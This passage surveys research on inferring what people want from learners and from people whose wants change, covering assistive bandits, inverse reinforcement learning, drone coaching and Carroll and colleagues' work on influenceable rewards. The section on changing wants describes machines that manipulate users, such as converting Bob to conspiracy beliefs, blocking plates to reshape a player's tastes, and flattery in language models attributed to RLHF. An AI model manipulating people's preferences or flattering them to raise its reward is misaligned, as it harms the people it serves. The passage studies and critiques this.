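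The observer also needs to know how the person explores. Suppose a viewer picks genres at random for the first month and then watches only the one they enjoyed most. This viewer can have low regret over a long period, but the observer can't tell from the timing of their choices how much worse the other genres were.

### Helping someone who is still exploring

*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies a machine that acts on a learner's behalf. In each round the learner asks for an option, the machine plays that option or a different one, and the learner sees what it played and receives the reward. The machine never sees the reward.

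If the person already knows what they want and makes only random slips, the machine can do well by playing whatever the person has asked for most often. Its total expected regret then stays bounded however long the game lasts, whereas the regret of someone learning an ordinary bandit alone keeps growing at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds.

The same machine can fail a person who is learning. Suppose a comedy is always worth 0.5 to a viewer, while a thriller is worth 1 seven times in ten and 0 otherwise. The viewer always asks for the genre with the best average so far. If the first thriller is worth 0, the viewer goes back to asking for comedies for good, and a machine that plays the most requested genre will keep playing them. Chan and colleagues prove that the machine can avoid such traps if the person asks for the option with the best average so far more often than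 any other. The machine plays every option from time to time, at a decreasing rate, and otherwise plays the most requested one, so that its average loss per round falls to zero.

People who learn better alone are not always easier to help. Under *win-stay-lose-shift*, a crude rule for rewards of 0 or 1, a person asks for the same option again after a 1 and a random different one after a 0. Someone who follows this rule alone never settles, so their regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. But the machine can infer exactly what the last reward was from each request, so it can use the best possible bandit strategy, as if it had observed the rewards itself.

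Chan and colleagues tested trained machines with five kinds of simulated learner, in games with four options and 50 rounds. The table shows how much the machine changed the total reward. An ε-greedy learner usually picks the option that has done best so far, but occasionally picks at random. The Gittins index is a near-optimal strategy for someone learning alone.

| How the person learns | Machine has the correct model | Machine assumes ε-greedy learning | Machine assumes the person already knows |
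|---|---|---|---|
| ε-greedy | 2.13 | 2.13 | −3.95 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | 3.75 | 0.94 | −1.97 |
| Thompson sampling | 0.60 | 0.33 | −0.19 |
| UCB with random noise | 2.43 | 1.76 | 1.28 |
| Gittins index | −0.71 | −1.09 | −1.50 |

With the correct model of learning, the machine roughly halved the regret of the win-stay-lose-shift learner to 3.5, close to the 3.2 that the Gittins learner had without help. It made the Gittins learner slightly worse because the machine's training was imperfect. When the machine assumed that the person already knew what they wanted, it did harm in four cases out of five. It helped every learner that had room to improve when it assumed ε-greedy learning, so a roughly right model of learning may be enough.

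Chan and colleagues also found that the machine did better when a person's requests carried more information about which option was best. Across 12 learning rules, the correlation between this information and the team's regret was −0.82.

These learners are all programs, and win-stay-lose-shift does so well only if the person keeps reacting to whatever the machine plays. A real viewer who asks for a comedy and gets a western may turn it off. When Chan and colleagues made the machine and the person take turns, so that the person always got what they chose, win-stay-lose-shift lost much of its advantage.

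### What an observer can be sure of

In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask what a machine can infer about a person's reward function R* without knowing the person's exact learning rule. The machine only observes the person and predicts R* at every step. The paper considers two broad kinds of learner.

A *no-regret learner* may choose in any way at all, provided that the total loss over T steps is limited:

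Σ_t [ R*(a*) − R*(a_t) ] ≤ f(T)

Here a* is the best action, a_t is the action at step t, and f(T) grows more slowly than T, so the average loss per step falls to zero.

A *Boltzmann learner* has an estimate R̂_t of the rewards at each step, and picks each action with probability proportional to exp(βR̂_t(a)). The estimates must converge on the truth:

Σ_t max_a | R̂_t(a) − R*(a) | ≤ f(T)

A Boltzmann learner with a fixed β keeps making mistakes even when their estimates are exact, unlike a no-regret learner, who ends up choosing almost perfectly.

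A machine can assist a no-regret learner by copying it. After each of the learner's choices, the machine predicts a reward of 1 for the action just taken and 0 for all others. Acting on this prediction means repeating the learner's last action, so at each step the machine loses what the learner lost one step earlier. Those losses add up to at most f(T). The machine's first action is a guess, which loses at most 1 if rewards lie between 0 and 1, so its total loss is at most 1 + f(T). If f(T) is √T, the total is at most 101 over 10,000 films, or about 0.01 per film.

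This guarantees only that the machine is never much worse than the viewer. The machine gives the viewer no help, and if the service runs out of thrillers, it has no basis for suggesting anything else.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues extend the bound to environments with several states, where the machine copies the learner's last action in each state and loses at most |S| + f(T), with |S| the number of states. Their argument allows a loss of 1 for the first guess in each state, which is too little when a mistake can't be undone. For example, if one turn leads to a good road and the other to a permanent dead end, a machine that guesses wrong at the start loses reward at every later step.

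Observing a no-regret learner may not reveal their full reward. For example, a viewer who only ever watches thrillers has no regret whether they enjoy only thrillers or enjoy every genre equally. The viewing record is the same in both cases, so the machine's prediction must be far from the truth in at least one of them, however long the record is. Guo and colleagues could recover rewards because they assumed a particular way of exploring, whereas a no-regret learner may not explore at all.

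*Averaging for a Boltzmann learner.* The machine calculates the share p_t(a) of past choices that went to each action, and inverts the Boltzmann formula:

R_t(a) = (1/β) [ log p_t(a) − average of log p_t over all actions ] + constant

Estimating the rewards this way requires knowing β and assuming that the sum of all the rewards is known, which fixes the additive constant. Suppose thrillers are better than comedies by 2 and β is 1, but for the first 100 films the viewer thinks they are equally good and picks each half the time. After that, the viewer knows how much better thrillers are and picks them 88 per cent of the time. The machine's estimate of the difference is 0 after 100 films, 0.8 after 200, 1.7 after 1,000 and 1.96 after 10,000. The estimate gets closer to 2 because the early choices, though still in the record, make up a smaller and smaller share of it.

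An observer who thought the viewer wasn't learning would make the same calculation. The standard model therefore slowly converges on the right answer about a Boltzmann learner. It goes wrong about the viewer who settled on thrillers because that viewer stopped choosing other genres altogether, which a Boltzmann learner with a fixed β never does. The error bound also gets weaker when the person rarely picks some option. With β at 1, a viewer who values westerns 5 less than thrillers will pick westerns less than 1 per cent of the time, which loosens the bound by a factor of more than 100.

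Abdel Sadek and colleagues sum up the cases as follows:

| What the machine has to get right | No-regret learner | Boltzmann learner |
|---|---|---|
| The best action | Proved, by copying | Conjectured |
| How often a Boltzmann-rational person would take each action | Impossible | Conjectured |
| The reward of every action | Impossible | Proved, by averaging |

For a single repeated choice, the conjectured cases are already partly settled. If every predicted reward is within ε of the truth, the action with the highest predicted reward is at most 2ε worse than the best action, so the averaging result implies that the average loss falls to zero. A similar argument works for the choice probabilities. A sharper bound that doesn't weaken when the person rarely takes some action remains unproved.

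Economists have inferred values from no-regret learners when they knew more about the form of the reward. Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015), in *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, do this for advertisers who bid for space beside search results. If the payoff is the value of a click minus its price, an observer who knows the prices needs only the value to calculate what any other bid would have earned. *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics* (2016) estimates it as the value, from 1 to 60, that gives the bidder the least regret. For example, a bidder might keep bidding 10 when a bid of 20 would have bought a click for 15. They would have nothing to regret if a click were worth 12 to them, but would have missed a gain of 25 each time if it were worth 40.

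Another approach is to infer what the learner believes about the rewards. *Learning from a Bandit Learner* (Petriconi, Menet and Vernade, 2026) studies learners whose chance of picking an option depends on how good they think it is and how uncertain they are. If the observer knows what the learner assumed at the start and how variable the rewards are, it can calculate the uncertainty from the number of times the learner has tried each option. Suppose a learner who follows one such rule picks thrillers 84 per cent of the time and horror 16 per cent. If the learner's uncertainty is 0.1 for thrillers and 0.3 for horror, they think thrillers are better by 0.4. If they choose in the same proportions later, when both uncertainties have halved, they think the difference is only 0.2.

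The method works only while the learner is still exploring. Once they pick thrillers almost every time, a tiny error in their estimated choice probabilities becomes a large error in the inferred difference. Petriconi and colleagues tested it only in simulations. Knowing a viewer's beliefs helps predict what they will watch next. But a viewer who gave up westerns after one bad film may be wrong about westerns, and a machine that makes the same mistake can't correct it.

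### Inferring a reward from the direction of improvement

A person learning to drive on a new circuit changes their whole policy from week to week. An observer who can estimate the policy before and after some practice can infer from the change what the learner was trying to improve.

Jacq, Geist and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from a Learner*, assume that the learner works out the value of each action under the old policy π₁, including a bonus for spread, and then moves to a new policy π₂ that is exponential in those values. The observer can reverse this step:

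r(s, a) = α log π₂(a | s) + αγ E[ KL( π₁ ‖ π₂ ) at the next state ]

The first term recovers the learner's values, up to a constant in each state. Those values are for a learner that keeps following the old policy, and the second term corrects for this. The result equals the true reward up to potential shaping. If the learner has stopped improving, the two policies are the same, the second term is zero, and the formula reduces to the usual one for a maximum-causal-entropy expert.

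In a small grid, Jacq and colleagues gave the observer a learner's exact policies before and after a single step of improvement, which scored −19.7 and 0.72. A machine trained on the reward inferred from them reached the maximum score, 5.68. When the policies were estimated from samples of behaviour, the machine still beat three of four kinds of learner. It did slightly worse than the fourth, which used Q-learning, a standard method that doesn't fit the assumption about how the learner improves.

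Jacq and colleagues also tested simulated robots, using a scale on which the learner's first recorded policy scores 0 and its last scores 1. The observer scored between 1.40 and 1.54 on three robots, but −0.99 on Hopper, a one-legged robot that often falls over early in training. They suspect that the observer mistook lying on the ground for something the learner wanted.

Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, object that people sometimes get worse while they learn. They assume only that the learner adjusts the parameters θ of their policy in the direction that increases expected return most steeply:

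θ_new = θ_old + (step size) × (gradient of expected return)

If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the gradient of the return is linear in the same weights, so the observer can find them by least squares. A step in the direction of the gradient can lower the return if it is too large.

Suppose a viewer picks equally often among three genres, which are worth 8, 5 and 5 to them. With a step size of 1, one gradient step raises the share of the best genre from 33 to 58 per cent and lowers the others to 21 per cent each. A Boltzmann observer with β at 1 who sees only the new shares infers that the best genre is worth 1 more than each of the others. An observer who knows how the viewer learns recovers the true difference of 3, but would infer 6 if they wrongly assumed a step size of one half. The speed of learning and the scale of the reward are therefore as hard to separate as β and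 the scale of the reward.

Ramponi and colleagues compared the two methods on a grid with four kinds of learner. Their method recovered the rewards in every case, while Jacq and colleagues' method failed on a gradient learner and needed more steps for two others. Ramponi's method also succeeded on Hopper, but that comparison was uneven because it was given a short list of suitable features, while Jacq's had to learn the reward with a neural network. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) also assumes a gradient learner, and it treats the step size as known. All the learners in Jacq's and Ramponi's experiments were programs that improve by rules their designers chose. An observer of real people would have to establish how they learn before inferring what they want from their progress.

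### When help changes what the person learns

In the assistive bandit, the machine affects what the person finds out by choosing which arm to pull. Help can also prevent someone from learning a physical skill. For example, a person whose drone always corrects itself may never learn to fly it.

*AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) models coaching as a game in which the learner and the coach, a machine, have different rewards. The learner wants to fly well now, with help, while the coach is rewarded for how well the learner would fly if the help stopped. An assistance game requires a single shared reward, but it could also produce coaching if that reward included the person's later unassisted flights.

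The coach mixes the learner's commands with those of an expert program:

executed action = λ × (expert's action) + (1 − λ) × (learner's action)

The coach adjusts λ from moment to moment, separately for each control. To train it, Wang and colleagues simulated learners who are Boltzmann-rational with a β that rises with skill. After each success or failure, a learner's skill changes with some probability. Beginners gain most from successes, while more skilled learners gain more from their mistakes than beginners do. The coach's reward in training is the increase in the learner's skill, because calculating how every learner would fly alone takes a lot of computation.

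Three groups of 11 people, mostly beginners, then practised steering a simulated racing drone for about 40 minutes. Each person flew alone before and after the coaching.

| Type of help | Reduction in lap time | Fewer failures per lap |
|---|---|---|
| Trained coach | 27.9% (p = 0.005) | 3.52 (p < 0.001) |
| Help that fades on a fixed schedule | 11.3% (p = 0.21) | 2.00 (p = 0.027) |
| Smallest correction that keeps the flight safe | 6.2% (p = 0.62) | 1.11 (p = 0.38) |

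Wang and colleagues conclude that their coach beats the alternatives. The evidence is only suggestive, since the direct comparisons between groups had p-values from 0.09 to 0.16. No group practised without help, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from coaching and how much from 40 minutes of flying. The final test came straight after training, so it didn't measure how much people remembered later.

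The coach was given the pilots' goal, to fly the course quickly without crashing, and had to infer only their skill. To measure that skill without assistance, it had each pilot fly one lap alone after every three coached laps. Assistance would also make it harder for a machine to infer a pilot's goal, because the path of an assisted drone partly reflects the expert program's goal. The machine would have to use the pilot's own commands, and those may change once the pilot expects the machine to correct them.

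## People whose wants change, and machines that can change them

A drone pilot who gets better at flying usually still wants the same things as before, but people's wants can change too. Someone who was hungry before lunch isn't hungry afterwards, and someone who loved thrillers at twenty may prefer documentaries at forty. A machine that only observes such changes has to infer a reward function that changes over time. If the machine's own actions can cause these changes, its designer must also decide which version of the person it should serve.

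### Why a changing reward is harder to infer

Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) point out in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* that an animal walking from A to B may like B or dislike A. If the reward is fixed, an observer can find out which by watching for longer, because an animal that likes B will stay there and one that only dislikes A may wander on. If the reward can change at every step, later behaviour shows only what the animal wants by then. An animal that leaves B may have liked it on arrival and then lost interest.

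For a maximum-causal-entropy chooser with α at 1 and a deadline, every reward function that explains the behaviour has the form

r_t(s, a) = log π_t(a | s) + ν_t(s) − γ E[ ν_t+1(s′) ]

where π_t is the policy at time t and ν_t is any function that gives a number to each state, with ν zero at the deadline. This is potential shaping again, but with a separate free function for every time step. In a grid of 25 squares, with five actions and 50 steps, a changing reward function has 6,250 entries. Perfect knowledge of the policy supplies only 5,000 independent numbers, so 1,250 remain undetermined. A fixed reward function has just 125 entries.

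Setting ν to zero gives Rawat and Rust's log-probability reward, so a freely changing reward can explain any record, even one from someone who was only learning and whose tastes never changed. To get a useful answer, the observer has to assume something about how wants change.

### Mice that want water and then want to go home

Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, assume that the reward is a mixture of a few fixed maps and that the mixture drifts smoothly:

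r_t(s) = w₁,t u₁(s) + w₂,t u₂(s) + …

Each u is a map that gives a reward to every place, and its weight w changes by a small random amount from one step to the next. Mathematicians call such a reward *low rank*, because the rewards at every time step are combinations of the same few maps. With 127 places, 20 time steps and two maps, the number of unknowns falls from 2,540 to 294, and many of those are correlated because each weight stays close to its previous value.

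Ashwood and colleagues applied a model in which rewards change over time to recordings of mice in a dark maze with 127 junctions and dead ends. Ten thirsty mice could find water at one dead end. Ten others were not thirsty and had no water in the maze. Each mouse made more than a hundred trips from its home over seven hours. For the thirsty mice, the model needed only two reward maps, one with a high reward at the water and the other at home. Water was worth more at the start of a trip, but home was worth more after about six seconds. The other mice also had a home map, but their second map spread reward over much of the maze, which Ashwood and colleagues interpret as a wish to explore. On trips held back from the fitting, the model predicted both groups' behaviour far better than two standard methods with a fixed reward.

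That comparison shows that a mouse's location doesn't determine what it does next. It is weaker evidence that the mouse's wants changed, because a mouse that always wants to drink when thirsty and to go home otherwise would behave the same way. If the state included thirst, one fixed reward function could describe this behaviour. But the observer can't see thirst, so the drifting weights are a way to estimate its effect.

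The method also needs many examples of the same change, and a person who changes career at forty provides only one. Ashwood and colleagues say that it needs more than a hundred trips. They used a clustering program to pick out trips that resembled one another, then pooled about 200 for each group. The clustering happened to remove each mouse's first 25 or so trips, when it was still learning the maze.

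### Drift or sudden switches

Other researchers doubt that wants drift. The same laboratory had found that mice in a simpler task alternate between distinct strategies, and *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) replaces the drifting weights with separate reward functions that the animal switches between. The chance of a switch depends only on which reward function is active. This describes thirst poorly, because a mouse that has been drinking for a minute is modelled as no more likely to stop than one that has just begun, even though drinking reduces thirst.

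Ke, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*, also let the chance of a switch depend on the animal's location. A mouse beside the water has probably just drunk and is likely to turn to something else, while one far away may be getting thirsty again. They also let the reward depend on the last few places the animal visited. On two sets of animal recordings, this model outperformed versions without the history. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (2026) goes further and lets switches depend on experience that builds up over time, such as fatigue.

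Shehab and colleagues make no assumption about what triggers a switch in reward and look for the explanation with the fewest switches. Their algorithm starts at the last time step and works backwards, extending a stretch of time for as long as a single fixed reward can explain all the behaviour in it. When no single reward can, the algorithm records a switch and begins a new stretch. Because each stretch reaches back as far as possible, no other explanation has fewer switches.

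They tested the algorithm on a 25-square grid over 50 time steps, with five switches at random moments, and repeated the test for ten sets of rewards. Given the exact policy, the algorithm found all five switches every time. It did worse when it had to estimate the policy from recordings. The last column measures how well the inferred stretches match the true ones, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the average score for guessing.

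| Recordings of the 50 steps | Switches found, out of 5 | Match with the true stretches |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000,000 | 5.0 | 1.00 |
| 4,000,000 | 4.8 | 0.97 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.5 | 0.73 |
| 200,000 | 1.1 | 0.39 |

It may seem odd that 200,000 recordings are too few. Spread evenly over 25 squares, they give 8,000 observations of each square at each time step. The algorithm allows for sampling error, and with n observations of an action that has probability p, its margin on the log-probability is

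ε / (p − ε), where ε = √( log(2/(1 − δ)) / 2n )

With the confidence level δ at 0.9999, as in the test, and p at 0.2, the margin is 0.14. At the smallest switch, no entry of the reward function rose by more than 0.1, which is less than the margin, so a single fixed reward could fit the data from before and after the switch. Eight million recordings cut the margin to 0.02. Larger changes would take less data to detect, but the errors were always in the same direction. With too little data, someone whose wants have changed several times appears to have stable wants.

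Shehab and colleagues also tried keeping the assumption of a few maps but dropping the assumption of smooth drift. They inferred rewards in an open grid and used them to predict behaviour in two altered grids, one with walls and one with squares that were hard to leave. Their predictions were close to those made from the true reward and better than those from Ashwood and colleagues' method. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the older method was too slow to use as much data.

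The problem is much easier if the observer already knows when the wants changed. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* (Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker, 2025) uses a simulated snake that chases one target after another, and treats the stretch of behaviour for each target as a separate problem. For people, a known event such as the birth of a child might mark when their wants changed, but it would not show how.

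### When the machine's actions change the person

All of these methods treat changes in wants as something that happens by itself. A machine that talks to people or chooses what they read may be one of the causes. In an assistance game, the reward parameter θ is fixed from the start, so the machine can't affect it. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, remove that restriction. Their *Dynamic Reward Markov decision process* (DR-MDP) consists of

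- a set of states and a set of actions for the machine;
- a set Θ of cognitive states, where each θ covers everything that affects the person's evaluations, including preferences, beliefs and emotions;
- a transition function T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), so that an action can change the person as well as the world;
- a reward function R_θ(s, a, s′) for every θ.

Each reward function scores every possible step, including steps that happen while the person is in another cognitive state. A person can therefore object today to being manipulated tomorrow, even if they would enjoy it then.

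In the paper's central example, a machine can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns Bob into a believer, and doing nothing lets him go back to his original self. Original Bob scores each showing at −100 and being left alone at 10. Converted Bob scores each showing at 100 and being left alone at −100. Over ten steps, starting with original Bob, the totals are:

| Who scores the steps | Always show | Never show |
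|---|---|---|
| Original Bob | −1,000 | 100 |
| Converted Bob | 1,000 | −1,000 |
| Bob as he is at each step | 800 | 100 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 1,000 | 100 |

Original Bob and converted Bob disagree about which policy is best. Carroll and colleagues call a problem *normatively ambiguous* if no policy is best according to every reward function the person could come to have.

If the machine adds up Bob's scores as he gives them, converting him scores −100 at the first step and 100 at every later step. Over H steps, that totals 100(H − 1) − 100, compared with 10H for leaving him alone, so converting Bob gives the higher total whenever H is at least 3.

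### Eight ways to decide whose evaluation counts

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for the machine, and none works well in every case. A second example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), shows why. In it, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, though it wouldn't make him happy. An assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would hate it once he lived as a poet.

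| Objective | Who scores each step | What happens to Bob | What happens to Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person as they are at that step | Converted | Left alone |
| Final reward | The person as they are at the end | Converted | Pushed into poetry until the last step |
| Initial reward | The person as they were at the start | Left alone | Pushed into poetry |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would be by then without the machine | Left alone | Pushed into poetry |
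| Constrained real-time reward | As for real-time reward, but the machine may not alter how the person changes | Left alone | Left alone |
| Myopic reward | The person as they are now, looking one step ahead | Left alone | Pushed into poetry |
| Privileged reward | One self, chosen in advance | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
| ParetoUD | Every self, each with a veto | Left alone | Left alone |

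*Real-time reward* gives the machine a reason to make people easier to please. Carroll and colleagues imagine a variant of Overcooked in which players come to enjoy whichever task they do more often. A player starts out liking to serve soup, but each soup needs three onions and only one plate, so a player who likes handling onions can get more enjoyment. The machine may therefore block the plates until the player gives up and starts carrying onions.

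*Final reward* is worse, because the person's objections along the way don't count at all. Even with a single step, the machine does best by converting Bob, who then scores his own conversion at 100. It keeps Derek writing and lets him stop just before the end, so that he admires poets again when he looks back.

Under *initial reward*, the machine has no reason to win over Bob's later self, but it may prevent changes that a person would welcome. If Bob is a believer when the machine learns his reward function, it will keep him a believer and convert him back if he changes his mind. In Derek's case, the machine does what he asked for at the start, which makes him miserable.

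*Natural shifts reward* is meant to avoid freezing the person's wants. The machine scores each step by the reward functions the person would probably have had by then if the machine had done nothing. But Derek, left alone, would go on wanting to be a poet, so the machine still pushes him to become one. The machine also cannot aim to improve the person's judgement beyond what would have happened anyway.

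*Constrained real-time reward* rules out influence directly, by allowing the machine only actions that leave the person's cognitive states developing as they would have without it. This protects Bob and Derek, but it would also stop a tutor from making a pupil curious about history. In most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, it prevents the machine from acting at all.

A machine with *myopic reward* can't plan to change a person's wants for the sake of later reward. It can still do harm, for example by recommending clickbait, which gets a click now but loses the reader's trust later. YouTube tried longer planning horizons partly to avoid this. But a longer horizon also lets a recommender find strategies that take many steps, such as making people addicted. Carroll and colleagues prove that real-time reward always leads to influence over a long enough horizon if the person has only two possible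 reward functions, the change from one to the other is permanent, and the average score after the change is higher than the best achievable without it.

*Privileged reward* evaluates everything by the one self the designer considers right. The outcome is good if the designer picks original Bob, but the objective doesn't specify which self to pick. Even choosing the right self may not be enough, since acting for ambitious Derek turns him into unhappy Derek.

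*ParetoUD* is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. A policy π is *unambiguously desirable* (UD) if every reachable self thinks it at least as good as the machine doing nothing:

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(do nothing), for every θ in Θ

where EU_θ is the expected total reward as scored by R_θ. Among these policies, the machine picks one that it can't improve for any self without making it worse for another. This can permit influence. In one example, Charlie drinks less water than he wants to, and ParetoUD lets the machine persuade him to aim higher, at the price of some anxiety. With Bob, every conspiracy theory that replaces an uneventful step costs original Bob 110, so even one showing in ten steps brings his total down from 100 to −10, and he vetoes it. The more the selves disagree, the closer the machine comes to being useless.

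Carroll and colleagues argue that common training methods already resemble some of these objectives. Training a recommender on clicks resembles optimising real-time reward, since each click comes from the person as they are at that moment. The usual form of RLHF resembles optimising final reward, because people judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have influenced them. This would help explain why language models flatter people. These resemblances are loose, and the paper's examples are small and invented. The examples prove that each objective can fail but don't show how often it would.

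### Whether conversation changes wants or beliefs

A chatbot that argues with people may change their opinions without changing their reward functions. Suppose a voter cares only about prices. The voter values a policy at 10 if it lowers them and at 0 if it doesn't, and values the alternative at 6. If the voter thinks the policy has an even chance of working, its expected value is 5 and the voter opposes it. If a chatbot persuades the voter that the chance is 70 per cent, the expected value rises to 7 and the voter supports the policy, even though the reward function is the same as before.

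An opinion score alone can't distinguish a change in what a voter expects the policy to do from a change in what the voter cares about. Researchers could also ask people what they expect the policy to do, or check whether the change carries over to choices that don't depend on those expectations. In the DR-MDP, both kinds of change count as changes in θ. Carroll and colleagues think it would be strange to call a new belief a new reward, but they expect methods that infer rewards from behaviour to confuse the two.

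Whether a person's beliefs or wants have changed matters for deciding which of their evaluations should count. If only a belief about prices has changed, the machine can in principle estimate what the person would choose with correct beliefs, and use the actual prices to judge between the earlier and later opinions. If the person now cares about something else, there may be no fact that settles which opinion should count.

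### Why better data can't say which self has authority

Carroll and colleagues assume the machine has a full description of each reward function the person could have and of how its actions change one into another. The conflict between original and converted Bob remains, so it can't be due to a lack of data. This problem differs from the one in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, where an observer couldn't tell what a person wanted, because here the wants of each self are given and they still don't determine which self the machine should favour.

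In a variation on the example, Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and a machine can nudge her to exercise. Tired Diana scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once a nudge has given her some energy, she scores nudges at 100 and being left alone at −100, even for times when she is tired. Her scores are the same as Bob's, and the machine's actions change her in the same way they change him. Many people would nudge Diana but not convert Bob. A rule that uses only the reward functions and transitions has to treat the two cases alike, so it gets at least one of them wrong.

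One could object that the model leaves out relevant facts, such as that conspiracy theories are false and exercise is healthy. Carroll and colleagues accept that a complete description might settle the matter, but they doubt that anyone could elicit all the relevant facts in settings as open as social media. A fuller description would help with Bob, whose conversion depends on false beliefs, but deciding that health should outweigh Diana's wish to be left in peace would still require a judgement.

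An old answer is to defer to an idealised version of the person. Roderick Firth's ideal observer knows everything, and Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004 that a machine should aim for what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. Nobody can observe this idealised person, so the machine would have to infer their wants from those of the actual person, which requires assumptions about which of the actual person's present reactions are mistakes.

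Others would defend real-time reward by arguing that if converted Bob really gains 100 at every step, converting him makes his life better on the whole, however distasteful that sounds. This argument works only if the scores of different selves are on a common scale, and the way a machine learns them doesn't guarantee that. Each self would also have a reason to exaggerate its scores, and no reason to stop at any particular number. Original Bob could protect himself by scoring a showing at −1,000, which lowers the ten-step total for conversion to −100. Converted Bob could reply by scoring each showing at 1,000, which raises the total to 8,000.

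Letting people evaluate changes in their own wants might help. Diana may want to be someone who exercises, and Bob may want not to become a conspiracy theorist. The DR-MDP can express such wishes only indirectly, and Carroll and colleagues suggest adding them. These wishes would distinguish Diana's case from Bob's without anyone else having to judge how either should live, but a persuasive machine could alter the wishes too.

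Carroll and colleagues don't expect a formula to settle the question. They point out that people help friends whose wants are changing, in ways most would accept, without a theory of which self matters. One familiar method is to follow instructions given in advance. In the paper's opening example, Alice asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, then later tells it to forget that and order her a burger. It seems reasonable to give some weight to the earlier request, since she made it with this moment in mind. But the same rule would let Bob, once converted, instruct his assistant never to show him anything that might change his mind back.

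## People who act in order to teach the machine

Alice told her assistant how to treat her later requests, but people can also communicate through ordinary actions. In *Showing versus Doing*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) give the example of someone who shows a novice how to cook a chicken and makes sure the novice sees them wash their hands after touching the raw meat. The standard model does not account for this, because it assumes that people act as though nobody were watching. Someone who knows that a machine is learning from them may accept a smaller reward now to make the machine more useful later.

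### A step onto the gravel

A person starts in the middle of the bottom row of a three-by-three grid and has to reach a workbench in one of the two top corners. Each step subtracts 1 from the reward, and stepping onto gravel subtracts another 1. Gravel covers the left and right squares of the bottom and middle rows. After the person's first step, a machine has to set off with a toolbox, which adds 10 if it is delivered to the person's bench and nothing if it is delivered to the other.

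Suppose the person wants the left bench. The route with the smallest penalty goes straight up the middle and turns left at the top, for a penalty of 3. But the best route to the right bench starts with the same step, so the machine can only guess which bench the person wants, and the toolbox is worth 5 on average. The person can expect a total of 2.

If the person steps left at once, they cross two squares of gravel, which lowers their total by 5. Someone who wanted the right bench would lose 6 after the same step, because they would have to come back. A machine that uses the Boltzmann model with β at 1 therefore favours the left bench by 2.7 to 1 and takes the toolbox there. The person's total is 10 − 5 = 5, so the gravel is worth crossing.

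### Why the expert's choice is not the best lesson

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the same thing can happen in an assistance game even when the machine expects people to ignore it. In their example, a person makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. A robot watches, then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Each paperclip is worth θ to the person and each staple is worth 1 − θ. The robot starts with a uniform prior over θ between 0 and 1.

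An *expert demonstration* is the choice that earns the most on the person's own turn, which is two staples if θ is below 0.5 and two paperclips if it is above. A robot that expects expert demonstrations responds to two staples by making 90 more.

If θ is 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each item is worth 1. The expert makes two staples and the robot adds 90, for a total of 46.92. If the person makes one of each instead, the robot makes 50 of each and the total is 51. The person's own items are worth 0.02 less, but the robot's are worth 4.1 more. The mixed choice is better for any θ between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 to 0.55, whereas an expert would make it only at exactly 0.5. The theorem establishes only that such games exist. If the most rewarding action already gives the machine all the information it needs, the person has no reason to choose another.

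Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then measured the benefit of teaching in a simulated navigation task. A program playing the human steered a robot around a grid for the first half of each game. In the second half, the robot started from a random square and acted on the reward it had inferred by maximum entropy IRL. The reward was a weighted sum of 3 or 10 features, and the researchers drew 500 sets of weights at random.

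The expert program went straight to the best square and stayed there, which taught the robot where that square was and little else. The teaching program chose the path τ that maximised

reward(τ) − η ‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²

Here φ(τ) is the total of each feature along the path, φ_θ is the total the robot would expect from someone with the true weights, and η sets how much reward to give up to teach the robot. In the illustrated example, this program's path visited both high-reward areas.

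Teaching led to lower regret and more accurate inferred rewards, on all three measures (F > 962 and p < 0.0001 for each). It worked best when the robot assumed a moderate β, because the robot learns little from a path if it expects choices to be either random or perfect. The teacher was a program that knew how the robot would interpret its path, so the experiment measures what people could gain by teaching, but not whether they would teach.

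### Machines that expect a lesson

If people do teach, a machine can learn more by taking this into account. Researchers describe the possibilities as levels of reasoning:

- A *literal* person acts for the reward alone, as in the standard model.
- A literal machine assumes that the person is literal.
- A *pedagogic* person chooses actions according to what a literal machine will make of them.
- A *pragmatic* machine assumes that the person is pedagogic.

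Ho and colleagues write the third level as

P(path | R, teaching) ∝ P(R | path)^α

where P(R | path) is the probability that a literal observer would assign to the true reward R after seeing the path, and α sets how hard the person tries to pick the most informative path.

At the workbenches, a pragmatic machine would model someone who wants the left bench as getting 5 from stepping left, 2 from going straight and −6 from stepping right, with the toolbox included. With β at 1, a step to the left favours the left bench by e¹¹, or about 60,000 to 1, compared with 2.7 to 1 for the literal machine.

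The levels could continue forever, since the person can reason about the pragmatic machine too. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) looks instead for an equilibrium, in which the person's choices and the machine's interpretation of them fit each other. In one of its simulated kitchens, a person wants soup, but the robot thinks they want salad, which needs spinach. The person does nothing for one turn. A literal robot learns little from this, but a pragmatic one infers that someone who wanted salad would have added the spinach, and switches to soup.

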